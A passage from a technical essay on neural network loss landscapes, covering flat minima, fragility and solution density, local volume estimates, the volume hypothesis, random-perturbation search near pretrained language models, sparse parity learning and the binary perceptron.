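SAM draws on an idea from Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1997 paper "Flat Minima". Flat minima have a low F, since their loss barely rises when the weights move. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued that flat minima should also generalize better to new data.

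Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued that flat solutions are simpler, as *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) summarises. Suppose a weight lies between −1 and 1. If it can be off by 0.05 without harm, only about 20 values are worth distinguishing, and just over 4 bits are enough to record it. If it can be off by only 0.00005, recording it takes more than 14 bits. A flat solution therefore has a shorter description, which leaves less room for the quirks of one dataset. They added that a solution should be about equally flat in every weight, and that flatness in a few directions isn't enough.

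*Closed-Form Steepest Descent Direction toward Flat Minima* (2026) cites numerous reports that seeking flat minima improves results on new data and lists several common training techniques that may work partly by reducing sharpness. Rofin and colleagues cite two studies of language models in which sharper models did worse after fine-tuning on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

The evidence against a general rule that flatter solutions do better on new data has also grown. Besides the objection that rescaling can make any minimum look sharp, *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points to theoretical and experimental work on sharp solutions that do well on new data, and to experiments in which flatter solutions did worse. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) explains why this can happen. Some tasks require a network to draw a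 tight boundary between two categories, and a tighter boundary can make the solution sharper even when the network classifies every new case correctly.

Flatness is thus a useful sign in some comparisons between similar networks, but an unreliable one across different tasks. Its link to tolerance of weight changes, however, holds by definition. For example, the models that Watts and colleagues trained with SAM initially predicted text about as well as the ordinary models or slightly worse, and showed an advantage only after their weights were changed.

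### Two networks that draw the same skull

Networks with the same loss can compute different functions. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) removed this difference by comparing networks that produce practically the same picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and its distance from the centre, and returns a colour. The picture therefore shows the network's output for every input.

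The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. A visitor chose one or more of 15 pictures as parents, and a variant of NEAT altered the networks that generated them to make the next generation. The search was open-ended, because the site set no target and visitors followed whatever looked interesting. One line of descent led to a picture of a nearly symmetrical skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull's network into regular layers without changing what it computes. They then trained the same architecture from new random weights by gradient descent to reproduce the skull, which it did almost perfectly.

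Varying single weights had very different effects on the two networks. In the Picbreeder network, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made the skull wink, while the picture remained recognisably a skull. In the network trained by gradient descent, varying a weight warped the image and usually destroyed its symmetry. Symmetry appeared in the early layers of the Picbreeder network, but only at the output of the other. The way a search finds a solution can therefore affect how the solution responds to change, even when the results look the same.

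Kumar and colleagues chose which examples to print, but they aimed for ones typical of each network and released the full set. They found the same contrast for two other Picbreeder images, and when they moved the skull networks' weights in random directions. However, they judged by eye whether a change was orderly and did not calculate anything like F. The Picbreeder network's advantage is clear only if the score is whether the picture still shows a skull. If the score were how closely the picture matched the original, pixel by pixel, a skull with a wider mouth would count as damage, and the Picbreeder network might be no less fragile than the other.

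The comparison also doesn't show what caused the difference. Unlike the gradient descent run, Picbreeder used mutation, grew its networks from small ones, relied on human taste and had no fixed target. Kumar and colleagues consider the lack of a fixed target most important, and expect that evolution towards one would often produce similar disorder. Selection may also have contributed. Visitors could choose only among mutated images, so networks that still produced good images after mutation had more chances to leave descendants.

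## Why a robust solution can still be rare

A robust solution can still be rare because fragility depends only on nearby candidates, while rarity depends on the whole search space. Solution density is the share of candidates in a given region that work well enough. Among the near neighbours of a solution with fragility F, the density is 1 − F, so almost all of a robust solution's near neighbours work. The solution is still rare if the density over the entire space is tiny. Tests with noise, rounding and deletion measure the density close to a trained network, so they don't show how often a random draw of weights would work.

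### Robust but rare, fragile but common

Suppose a network has 1,000 weights, each between 0 and 1, and works as long as every weight is between 0.25 and 0.75. A network with every weight at 0.5 is robust, because a weight has to move by five standard deviations before Gaussian noise with σ = 0.05 breaks the network. This happens to at least one of the 1,000 weights in fewer than one in 1,000 trials. But a weight drawn uniformly at random is in the working range only half the time, so the probability that all 1,000 are in range is (1/2)^1000, or about 1 in 10^301, which is far too low for random search to find a working network in practice.

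Local search could easily find the solution if the score were the number of weights in range. It could redraw one weight at a time and undo any change that lowered the score. Each pass through the weights would fix about half of those still out of range, so a dozen passes, or 12,000 trials, would usually be enough. If the score recorded only whether the whole network worked, it would stay the same until every weight was in range, and local search would do no better than guessing, however robust the solution was.

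A solution can also be fragile but common. Suppose a string of zeros and ones works if it contains an even number of ones. Flipping any single digit of a working string breaks it, so F is 1 for single flips, as it is for a password. But half of all strings work, so random search needs two draws on average to find one. Of the eight strings of length three, for example, 000, 011, 101 and 110 work. F again depends on the size of the change, because flipping two different digits of a working string always gives another working string, so F is 0 for double flips.

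A password is both fragile and rare, so the effects of the two properties are easy to confuse. Guessing fails because correct passwords are rare. Fragility defeats local search, because a nearly correct password gives no sign that it is close.

### Local volume

Nobody can count the weight settings that work for a real network, but Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated a related quantity, the local volume. A trained network is surrounded by a region of networks that behave almost identically to it. The local volume is the probability that random starting weights, before any training, would fall in that region. Unlike ordinary volume, which rescaling can make infinite, this probability is at most 1.

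KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here, a network counts as almost identical to the trained one if the KL divergence between their predictions on held-out data is below 0.01. The region contains only the networks that one can reach from the trained one in a straight line without crossing that limit.

The procedure picks a random direction, moves along it away from the trained network, and finds the distance r at which the divergence reaches the limit. It repeats this for many directions. In n dimensions, ordinary volume is proportional to the average of rⁿ over all directions. The procedure also weights each stretch of each line by how likely the starting distribution is to produce networks there.

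With millions of dimensions, this simple version badly underestimates the volume, because the regions are long in some directions and thin in others. Take an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions that extends 100 units from its centre along half of its axes and 1 unit along the other half. A line from the centre in a random direction almost always has a large component along the short axes, so it reaches the surface after about 1.4 units. But the ellipsoid has the same volume as a ball of radius 10, the geometric mean of 1 and 100. The simple estimate is therefore too small by a factor of about 7^1000, or roughly 850 orders of magnitude.

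Scherlis and Belrose corrected for this by sampling the flatter directions more often and then dividing out the effect of the uneven sampling. They found the flat directions from the record that Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, keeps of how steep the loss has been for each weight. The chance that their method's estimate is too high by m orders of magnitude is at most 1 in 10^m, so when two versions of the method disagree, the larger figure is almost certainly the better one.

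For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, they estimated a local volume of about 1 in 10^(3.6×10^8), a one followed by 360 million zeros. They compare this to picking one particular atom at random from the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row. That is almost 12 zeros per weight, compared with 0.3 in the example with 1,000 weights.

A local volume can be small because the network tolerates little change to its weights, or because training has moved the weights to values that the starting distribution rarely produces. Only the first is fragility, so Pythia's small local volume doesn't show that it is fragile. That volume also covers only one region of weight space. Swapping the two hidden units of the XOR network, along with their connections, gives a network with the same function elsewhere in weight space, and a large network has an enormous number of such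 copies. The share of all weight settings that work as well as Pythia's must therefore be larger than its local volume, though nobody knows by how much.

Pythia's local volume fell steeply early in training and then more steadily. Scherlis and Belrose expected a decline, because a network that has learned more should need a longer description, and a smaller region takes more information to specify. They also compared two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights each. One was trained normally, and the other, the "poisoned" network, was also trained to do badly on a separate set of images. The poisoned network ended with the smaller local volume, even when they measured it on training images that both networks handled equally well. For much of training, however, its local volume had been larger.

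Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the true values. The correction raised the estimates considerably, and a better one might raise them again. The researchers rely more on comparisons between estimates than on the absolute numbers, because the estimates moved in the expected direction during training and after poisoning.

### The volume hypothesis and Guess and Check

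A large network can fit its training data in many ways, and some of these fail badly on new data. Gradient descent usually finds one that does well. According to the volume hypothesis, it does so because networks that do well on new data take up much more of the weight space than other networks that fit the training data equally well. If so, almost any method that fits the data would tend to find a good network.

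Chiang, Ni and colleagues, in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, tested this using a method called Guess and Check. It draws every weight at random between −1 and 1, checks whether the network classifies all the training examples correctly, and starts again if it does not. They used LeNet, a small image classifier with over 10,000 weights, on two classes of images with between 2 and 32 training examples. They compared the guessed networks with networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual form of gradient descent, which estimates each slope from a few examples. When both had a similar loss, the guessed networks did about as well on the test examples as the trained ones, even though the architecture is flexible enough to get every training example right and all 10,000 test examples wrong.

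The training sets had to be tiny because guessing every label correctly quickly becomes improbable. With two classes, coin flips would correctly label all 16 examples once in 65,536 tries on average, and all 32 examples once in about 4 billion.

According to *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024), Guess and Check matched SGD largely because of the choice of starting weights. Peleg and Hein collected 2,000 LeNet networks per method, each fitted to 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With starting weights between −1 and 1, SGD averaged 83.6% on test images and Guess and Check 82.8%. But weights that large produce large outputs, so the loss almost vanishes once every training image is classified correctly, and SGD practically stops. With standard, smaller starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess and Check didn't benefit, because shrinking all the weights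 in a layer of this network leaves its classifications unchanged. SGD also improved nearly all the networks found by Guess and Check when it started from them, even though those networks already fitted the training data perfectly.

The network's width and depth matter as well. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorization, a model of a neural network simple enough for exact proofs. They proved that as the network gets wider, Guess and Check eventually does no better on new data than a random draw that ignores the training data. They also proved, under somewhat different assumptions, that Guess and Check's performance on new data becomes perfect as the network gets deeper. But Peleg and Hein found that extra depth hurt both methods in their experiments, so the effect of depth on real networks is unsettled.

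Larger training sets seem to favour the hypothesis. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) studied networks with up to about 150,000 weights, each either 1 or −1. It used a random walk, rather than random guessing, to estimate how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. The walk steers away from combinations it has already visited often. The table gives the results for one architecture on handwritten digits. The second column is the test accuracy most common among all networks that fit the training images.

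| Training images | Typical fitting network | Gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

The gap also shrank overall in their other set-ups, though in a few it widened again between 300 and 600 images. Pakman and colleagues suggest that this explains the conflicting results, because Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 examples, while Yang and colleagues, who found support for the hypothesis in 2026, had used far more. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) had also found support for the hypothesis. In a small network that learned to separate two spirals, the most common solutions had very high test accuracy.

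The amount of training data also affects which solutions have the most volume. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* argues that when the training set is small, these solutions can do poorly on new data. The volume hypothesis can therefore hold for a dataset but fail for a smaller sample of it.

Even if the hypothesis is true, good networks can be extremely rare among random draws. The hypothesis is only about differences among networks that fit the training data, not about how many random draws fit it. If one draw in 10^100 fit the training data and 99% of those did well on new data, the hypothesis would be correct, but random search would still be hopeless.

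### Solution density near pretrained weights

Random search looks much better if it starts from a pretrained language model. In the notation used for F, Gan and Isola defined solution density for this case as

δ(m) = P[ R(θ + σε) ≥ R(θ) + m ]

where θ is now the list of pretrained weights and σ is 0.001. This is the share of random changes that raise the score by at least m, and at m = 0 it equals 1 − F.

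They measured this density in Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 32 billion weights by testing 500 randomly changed copies of each model. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the share of copies that did at least as well as the original rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8% to 60%. At m = 0, the largest model's F on GSM8K is therefore only 36%, even though getting one fewer question right counts as breaking.

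Most of the improved copies were specialists. Across seven tasks in maths, programming, writing and chemistry, a copy that ranked high on one task often ranked low on another, and this pattern was stronger in larger models. Pretraining reduces the average loss over varied text, and the weights that are best on average needn't be the best for any single task. Gan and Isola point out that a minimum can look flat on the pretraining loss while scores on individual tasks rise and fall sharply around it.

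Random changes to billions of weights may help so often because only a few directions matter for a given task. *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues, 2026) cites a method that reached 91% on GSM8K with a Qwen2.5 model by training just 13 numbers. In the example with 1,000 weights, the odds were 1 in 10^301 because every weight had to be in range. If only ten weights mattered, the odds would be 1 in 1,024.

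### RandOpt and evolution strategies

Gan and Isola's method, RandOpt, scores randomly changed copies of a pretrained model and has the best 50 vote. It makes 5,000 copies, with σ set to 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003, and scores each on 200 examples of the task. No copy depends on the result of another, so with enough processors all 5,000 can run at once. Evolution strategies instead combine each round's random changes, weighted by their scores, into a single step. The step moves the weights towards the changes that did well, and the next round starts from there. In Gan and Isola's comparison, evolution strategies used 30 copies in each of 167 rounds, about as many evaluations in total as RandOpt's 5,000.

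The GSM8K scores, in per cent, show how much of the gain depends on voting:

| Model | Original | Original, voting | RandOpt | Evolution strategies | Evolution strategies, voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 39.9 | 41.0 | 54.1 | 42.6 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.8 | 69.1 | 76.4 | 71.7 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 79.8 | 82.5 | 87.1 | 85.8 | 87.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.8 | 72.2 | 86.7 | 82.4 | 87.5 |

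RandOpt beat evolution strategies in all four models, but evolution strategies won in all four when they also used voting. With only its best copy, RandOpt scored 67.9% on the 1.5-billion-weight model, so about half of its gain there came from finding a better copy and the rest from the vote. In the smallest model, none of the 500 changed copies in the density test had matched the original on GSM8K, yet RandOpt gained 14 points, so most of that gain probably came from combining varied answers.

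Some of the improvement also came from better formatting. The GSM8K instructions require the final answer to follow a particular marker, and a strict checker rejects a correct number placed elsewhere. Gan and Isola sorted the 1,319 test questions by how the 3-billion-weight model's answers had changed. RandOpt got 86.7% of the questions right, including 19.0% where the original model had found the right number but formatted it incorrectly, and 12.3% where it had given a wrong answer. Formatting accounted for about three-fifths of the new correct answers. It also accounted for a large part of the gain from GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method.

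### Replications and critiques

When Dufour and colleagues reproduced the gains on OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, scores rose by 2.1 points on GSM8K instead of the reported 6.6, and by 19.0 instead of 13.1 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. They then narrowed down what the method needs and found that changing any single component in the first of the model's many blocks gave at least 85% of the full gain on Countdown.

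They also tested plain voting, which takes the most common answer from a model with unchanged weights and the usual randomness in word choice. It was right on 92.1% of Countdown problems, compared with 91.7% for RandOpt. Gan and Isola had reported only 66.8% for plain voting on the same model and task, so their comparison probably made RandOpt look more necessary than it was. Plain voting did worse relative to RandOpt in weaker models, because many of the answers were bad and RandOpt removes the worst copies of the model before the vote.

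Cendra and colleagues tried RandOpt on Qwen2.5 models of up to 3 billion weights, using 200 and 1,000 copies. In preliminary results for the 1.5-billion-weight model, the best of 1,000 copies scored 66.1% on GSM8K, compared with 61.5% for the original model. On MATH-500, the best copy scored 39.8% and the original 41.0%, but a vote among the best 20 copies reached 53.6%.

They compared this with Bayesian optimization, which uses the scores so far to predict which changes are worth trying next. In 200 trials, limited to combinations of 64 random directions, it found single copies that matched or beat RandOpt's best of 1,000 in most settings. This guided search helped most where good copies were rarest, which was on Countdown in the smallest model. There it scored 9.3% against RandOpt's 6.8%.

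Cendra and colleagues also found a problem with selecting the top copies on a small set of examples. In one GSM8K run, the top copies' scores on the 200 selection examples rose from about 80% to 88%, but their accuracy on new questions stayed at about 68%, so the eight-point gain was luck. A density measured on few examples can be too high for the same reason, especially for large m.

These critiques concern the explanation for RandOpt's gains more than the density measurements, which score each changed copy separately, without a vote. Dufour and colleagues accept that useful structure may exist near pretrained weights, and argue only that the gains don't require it.

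### The starting point

Solution density drops sharply when the starting weights are untrained. Gan and Isola ran RandOpt on Countdown from random starting weights, and accuracy stayed near zero at every model size. Pretraining alone wasn't enough, since RandOpt also failed to improve a pretrained GPT-2 with 0.1 billion weights.

They reproduced the contrast in a small network that predicts how a curve continues. They made 1,000 copies of the network with randomly changed weights, gave them the beginning of a straight line, and looked for copies that continued it correctly. Without pretraining, small changes barely altered the predictions, and larger ones altered them without producing a good continuation. After pretraining on a mixture of waves, lines and other shapes, the original network often continued the line wrongly, but some of the changed copies got it right. After pretraining on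 lines alone, the original was already almost perfect, and random changes did not improve it.

The high densities near large Qwen2.5 models are therefore compatible with the tiny local volume of Pythia 31M. Density measures the share of good networks close to a pretrained one, while local volume measures the chance of reaching a particular trained network's region from scratch. RandOpt can rely on guessing because gradient descent has already moved the weights most of the way to a good solution during pretraining. Its accuracy levelled off as the number of copies grew. Gan and Isola suggest that further progress may require searching farther from the pretrained weights, where good solutions could again be too rare to guess.

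## When local search can find a fragile solution

Shah's case against a sudden jump depends on his claim, in the comments under the Alignment Newsletter, that local search cannot find fragile things unless you "get lucky" and start at the correct solution. This is true when every failed candidate gets the same score, but a solution can be fragile even when failed candidates get different scores.

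### A needle in a haystack

Suppose a device has 20 switches, works in exactly one of their 1,048,576 possible settings, and does nothing in the others. As with guessing a password, a failed test doesn't show which setting to try next, so flipping one switch at a time is no faster on average than trying the settings in any other order. A search that never repeats a setting needs about 524,000 tests on average. With 100 switches and a thousand tests a second, it would take about 20 billion billion years.

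This argument holds only if all the failures look alike. A pin tumbler lock opens only if every pin is at the right height, but lockpickers can open it one pin at a time because they can feel each pin set.

Gradient descent can also find the XOR network's solution, which was fragile to random changes in the last weight when the loss had to stay below 0.0001. Starting from −1.5 with a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent on that weight gets the loss below that limit in 18 steps. This works because the loss slopes towards the solution from far outside the narrow range of values that work.

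### Learning as a guide for evolution

*How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) simulates a population of organisms, each with a small neural network that has 20 possible connections. The network helps the organism only if exactly the right connections are present. One gene controls each connection. A gene can be 1 (connection present), 0 (connection absent) or ?, which leaves the organism a switch to set during its life. The organism learns by trying up to 1,000 random combinations of its switches, and stops if it finds the right network. Its offspring inherit the question marks, but not the settings it found.

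The simulation started with 1,000 random genomes, in which each gene was ? with probability one half, and 1 or 0 with probability one quarter each. An organism with even one wrong gene cannot learn the good network. Each gene has a 75% chance of not being wrong, so the share of starting genomes with no wrong gene is 0.75^20, or 0.3%, which is about three organisms in the population. These organisms have 13 question marks on average, and with 13 switches to set, a random trial succeeds once in 8,192. Overall, about one starting organism in 1,800 learns the good network.

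Learning has saved no effort up to this point. With 1,000 trials each, 1,800 organisms make 1.8 million tests, while guessing complete genomes would take about a million. The benefit comes when the organisms reproduce. Hinton and Nowlan made an organism's chance of becoming a parent proportional to 1 + 19n/1000, where n is the number of trials it had left when it found the good network. For genomes with no wrong gene, that works out as follows:

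| Question marks | Chance of learning the good network | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 1.01 |
| 15 | 3% | 1.3 |
| 10 | 62% | 7.9 |
| 5 | almost 100% | 19.4 |
| 0 | 100% | 20 |

Replacing a question mark with the right setting now raises fitness even if many others remain, so evolution can approach the solution step by step. Houghton (2024) explains in *Cooperation as well as learning* that learning gives value to part of a set of genes that would otherwise be useless until complete. The population solved the problem with far fewer than a million organisms, while evolution without learning never solved it.

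Learning also helped the population keep the solution. When a parent with all the right genes mates with a different organism, the offspring usually doesn't inherit the full combination. Hinton and Nowlan calculated that such a parent would have, on average, more than one equally good descendant in the next generation with learning, but fewer than one without it. Without learning, the solution would therefore die out even if evolution kept rediscovering it.

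Allowing question marks makes a perfect genome less fragile. If genes can only be 1 or 0, there are 20 ways to change one gene, and all of them are fatal. The question mark adds 20 more, which barely reduce fitness because the organism quickly learns the missing setting. F therefore falls from 1 to one half, although the network tolerates no more wrong connections than before. Neural architecture search has a similar structure, with an inner and an outer search.

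But the slope exists only where organisms can learn the good network within their lifetimes. With 40 genes instead of 20, and still 1,000 trials per life, it would take about a billion random organisms before one learned the good network. Hinton and Nowlan also point out that an organism has to recognise the good network when it finds it. Otherwise, it would keep changing its switches, and learning would be useless.

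Fontanari and Santos (2017) argue in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect* that the simulation showed only that evolution readily selects for the ability to learn. They dispute that it showed the Baldwin effect, in which behaviour that ancestors had to learn becomes innate. The last few genes might never become fixed because, as the table shows, an organism with five question marks is already almost as fit as one with none. This dispute matters less for the question about search, because the population found the good network either way.

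### Sparse parities

In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, learning added a slope that the original problem lacked. Some problems already have one, but the usual measures of performance don't show it. An example is the parity task, which is to determine whether the number of ones among certain inputs is odd. XOR is the parity of two inputs. In a sparse parity, only k of the n inputs count, and a learner has to work out which ones from labelled examples.

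If three of 50 inputs determine the label, there are 19,600 possible sets of three. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) note in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that a guess at the set gives no feedback unless it is exactly right. A guess with two correct inputs and one wrong one predicts the label no better than a coin flip. A search that moves from set to set therefore can't tell whether it is getting closer, and has to keep trying sets until it hits the right one.

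Neural networks trained by gradient descent found the solution anyway. Barak and colleagues tried 15 combinations of architecture and activation function on tasks with 10, 20 or 30 inputs, only two, three or four of which affected the answer. In every case, at some learning rate, at least a fifth of the random starts reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps. Accuracy usually stayed near 50% for a long time and then rose sharply, which on a graph looks just like blind guessing that eventually gets lucky.

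None of the million training runs finished almost at once. Some should have if training were blind guessing, which is as likely to succeed on the first try as on any later one. A run's length depended mainly on its starting weights and hardly at all on which random examples it used. Adding units to the network stopped helping beyond a certain width, whereas it should keep speeding up blind guessing, because a wider network amounts to more guesses at a time.

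A small example shows where the slope comes from. There are five inputs, each 1 or −1, and the label is the product of the two that matter. The model is one ReLU unit with all five weights at 1, and the loss is minus the label times the output. Averaged over all 32 combinations of inputs, the slope of the loss is −0.1875 for each of the two weights that matter and +0.0625 for each of the other three. The first step of gradient descent therefore raises the two weights that matter and lowers the other three, although a single unit of this kind can't compute the parity.

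The slopes differ because the unit is active only when most of its inputs are 1. Each slope depends on how strongly that condition correlates with the label times one input. Multiplying the label by one of the k inputs that determine it leaves a product of k − 1 inputs, while multiplying it by any other input gives a product of k + 1. The condition correlates more strongly with the shorter product.

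During the long plateau, the weights move steadily in the right direction while accuracy barely changes. Barak and colleagues could track this progress by measuring the largest distance any weight had moved from its starting value. For a simplified network, they proved that nearly all the training time passes before the error drops below 49%.

The slope gets fainter as more inputs matter. The number of examples needed to detect it grows roughly as n^(k−1), which for 50 inputs is 2,500 at k = 3 and about 2 × 10^15 at k = 10. If some labels are wrong at random, gradient descent needs a number of computational steps that grows as n to a power proportional to k, whatever the architecture. In the experiments, training times also grew faster with n on the larger tasks. The premise that local search can't find fragile things is therefore correct in practice when many inputs matter.

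If all the labels in such a task are correct, each example is a linear equation, and Gaussian elimination can find, without local search, the inputs that determine the label. Local search can also succeed if training gives credit for partial solutions. Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki proved in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) that a one-layer transformer can learn a parity in a single gradient step if training also supplies and scores the parities of smaller groups of inputs.

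### The binary perceptron

A problem can also have a vast number of solutions, nearly all of them fragile, and still be solvable because search finds the few robust ones. The binary perceptron is the best-studied example. It is a single unit with n weights, each 1 or −1, that must classify m random patterns correctly. It gets a pattern right if the weighted sum of the pattern's entries is on the correct side of zero. The number of patterns per weight, m/n, is called the density. Krauth and Mézard predicted in 1989 that solutions exist up to a density of about 0.833, and mathematicians have recently proved it.

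A typical solution is fragile because some of its sums are only just high enough. Suppose there are 10,000 weights and 5,000 patterns made up of 1s and −1s, and every sum has to be zero or more. If the sums are spread as they would be for random weights, but with the negative ones cut off, about 80 of them are exactly zero. Flipping a weight changes every sum by 2, and each of those 80 is as likely to go down as up. The flip is harmless only if all 80 go up, which happens about once in 10^24 flips, so almost certainly every one of the 10,000 possible flips breaks the solution.

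Gong and Li (2026), in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*, proved the much stronger result that, at every density above zero, all but a vanishing share of solutions differ from every other solution in at least a constant fraction of their n weights. Earlier proofs covered only symmetric versions of the problem, such as the one in which every sum must lie within a band around zero.

Gong and Li recount that in some related puzzles, the best known algorithms fail once the solutions become isolated like this. Yet *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance* (Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues, 2015) describes four simple algorithms that solve the perceptron at densities of up to 0.69 to 0.75, in time almost proportional to its size.

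Baldassi and colleagues started from a solution that one of these algorithms had found and took a random walk, flipping one weight at a time and moving only to other solutions. The walk reached a distance proportional to n from its starting point, whereas from a typical solution it could not have taken even one step. A calculation from statistical physics also supported the existence of rare, dense regions of solutions among the far more numerous isolated ones. *Learning may need only a few bits of synaptic precision* (2016) extends this picture to weights with more than two possible values.

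They also designed a search that looks for such regions directly. It scores a candidate by how many solutions surround it rather than by how many patterns it gets wrong. The search worked in nearly linear time up to a density of at least 0.65, while the running time of simulated annealing, a standard local search, grew exponentially. Evolution strategies use a related idea when they maximise the average score over a neighbourhood.

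Baldassi and colleagues relied on simulations and calculations that fall short of proof. Abbe, Li and Sly (2021), in *Binary perceptron*, proved part of these results for low densities. They showed that a connected cluster of solutions stretches almost from one end of the space to the other, so one can flip nearly every weight, one at a time, and have a working solution at each step. In the symmetric version, this cluster contains an exponentially small share of all solutions.

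They also gave an algorithm that finds solutions in the cluster in time proportional to n². It sets most of the weights arbitrarily and computes each pattern's sum so far. It then sets the next block of weights by majority vote among the patterns, and repeats this with smaller and smaller blocks, letting only the patterns furthest behind vote. The algorithm never revises a weight after setting it, so it isn't strictly a local search. Two of the four algorithms that Baldassi and colleagues describe are closer to local search, because they make simple local updates as each pattern comes in.

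Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* that a stable algorithm, one whose answer barely moves when the patterns change slightly, finds an isolated solution with a probability of at most about 0.842. A stable algorithm that almost always solves the problem almost never finds an isolated solution.

The proof involves changing the patterns slightly. If the algorithm reliably found isolated solutions both before and after the change, there would nearly always be exactly one solution near its original answer. But weight settings close to each other tend to satisfy the new patterns together, so a neighbourhood that often contains one solution must fairly often contain two.

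The table shows the range that the proofs and the simulations cover. The proved guarantees come from Kim and Roche (1998) and from *Discrepancy Algorithms for the Binary Perceptron* (Li, Schramm and Zhou, 2024).

| Density | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.005 | Kim and Roche's majority algorithm works | Proof |
| Up to 0.1 | Li, Schramm and Zhou's algorithm works | Proof |
| 0.69 to 0.75 | Highest densities that the simple algorithms reach | Simulation |
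| About 0.77 | The connected region around the dense clusters breaks up | Conjecture from physics |
| About 0.833 | The last solutions disappear | Proof |

No known efficient algorithm works close to 0.833, though Li, Schramm and Zhou think further work might close the gap. Abbe and colleagues left open whether efficient algorithms stop working at the density where the connected cluster disappears.

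A rival explanation is based on an overlap gap, a range of distances at which no two near-solutions ever lie from each other. Several classes of algorithms, including stable ones, fail when there is such a gap. But *Ultrametric OGP* (2026) points to a shortest-path problem that has one and is still easy to solve. For the symmetric perceptron, the densities at which researchers have found overlap gaps differ from the limit of about 1.58 predicted by the dense-region theory. *Parametric RDT approach to computational gap of symmetric binary perceptron* (2026) calls the cause of gaps between the solutions that exist and those that can be found "still a mystery". Separate evidence suggests that part of the difficulty is real. According to *Overlap Gap and Computational Thresholds in the Square Wave Perceptron* (2025), researchers have shown that the symmetric version is hard if certain problems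 about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard in the worst case.

The perceptron results support Shah's premise in one respect, since stable algorithms that succeed avoid the fragile solutions. But even if nearly all solutions to a problem are fragile, search may succeed by finding one of the rare robust ones. This may also partly explain why trained networks tolerate noise and rounding, since training ends only at solutions it can reach.

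### Drift through genomes and programs

A path can lead through candidates that are quite fragile. In 1970 the biologist John Maynard Smith compared protein evolution to a word game in which the player changes one letter at a time and every step has to be a word: WORD, WORE, GORE, GONE, GENE. Nearly nine in ten of the 100 ways to change one letter of WORD don't give an English word, but the few that do are enough to continue the game.

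Large search spaces make such paths more likely, because each candidate has more neighbours. A gene with 1,000 letters, each of which can change to one of three others, has 3,000 neighbours. If 99% of these changes destroy its function, the other 30 are harmless. But in the perceptron with 10,000 weights, a typical solution has no harmless flips, because the chance that flipping a given weight is harmless is about one in 10^24.

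Biologists call a set of genomes with the same function, linked by single mutations, a neutral network. Andreas Wagner studied such networks in RNA, a molecule whose sequence of letters determines the shape it folds into. Many sequences fold into the same shape, so a population can spread across them without losing that shape, and single mutations from different parts of the network lead to different new shapes. In *Robustness and evolvability* (2008), Wagner found that a robust sequence has fewer new shapes one mutation away. However, a population with a robust shape can reach more new shapes, because it can spread further while keeping the shape it has.

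New functions can therefore begin as small changes to old ones. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges gives the example of the proteins for seeing red and green, which are about 96% similar. A protein that detects green light is extremely unlikely to arise from scratch but fairly easy to make from one that detects red. Gyges argues more generally that the size of a search space doesn't matter if its working solutions are similar enough for search to move between them.

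Software has neutral networks too. In *Software Mutational Robustness* (2014), Schulte, Fry and colleagues randomly changed the code of 22 programs, and over 30% of the changes left a program still passing all its tests. This contrasts sharply with the forum claim that changing a single line would almost certainly break a hand-coded agent. A program can pass its tests and still behave differently in cases the tests don't cover, but the result depended little on how thorough the tests were. Some changes also fixed bugs that the original tests had missed, so drift through working programs can lead to better ones.

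If 30% of changes are harmless, a search that tests every change and keeps only the harmless ones needs about 33 tests to move ten changes away from the original program. If the changes act independently, making ten random changes at once would leave the program working only about once in 170,000 tries.

### Slopes and connected paths

Following the slope can also lead a search to the wrong place. Ballard, Das and colleagues (2017), in *Perspective*, counted the local minima in the loss of some very small networks. Gradient descent can stop at these points because every small step from them raises the loss. A network with three hidden units had 162 minima, and one with six had 19,045. The best minimum is usually much easier to find if the whole landscape slopes down towards it like a single funnel than if there are several funnels leading to different minima. But in these networks all the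 low minima classified new cases much as the best one did, so a search could do well without finding it.

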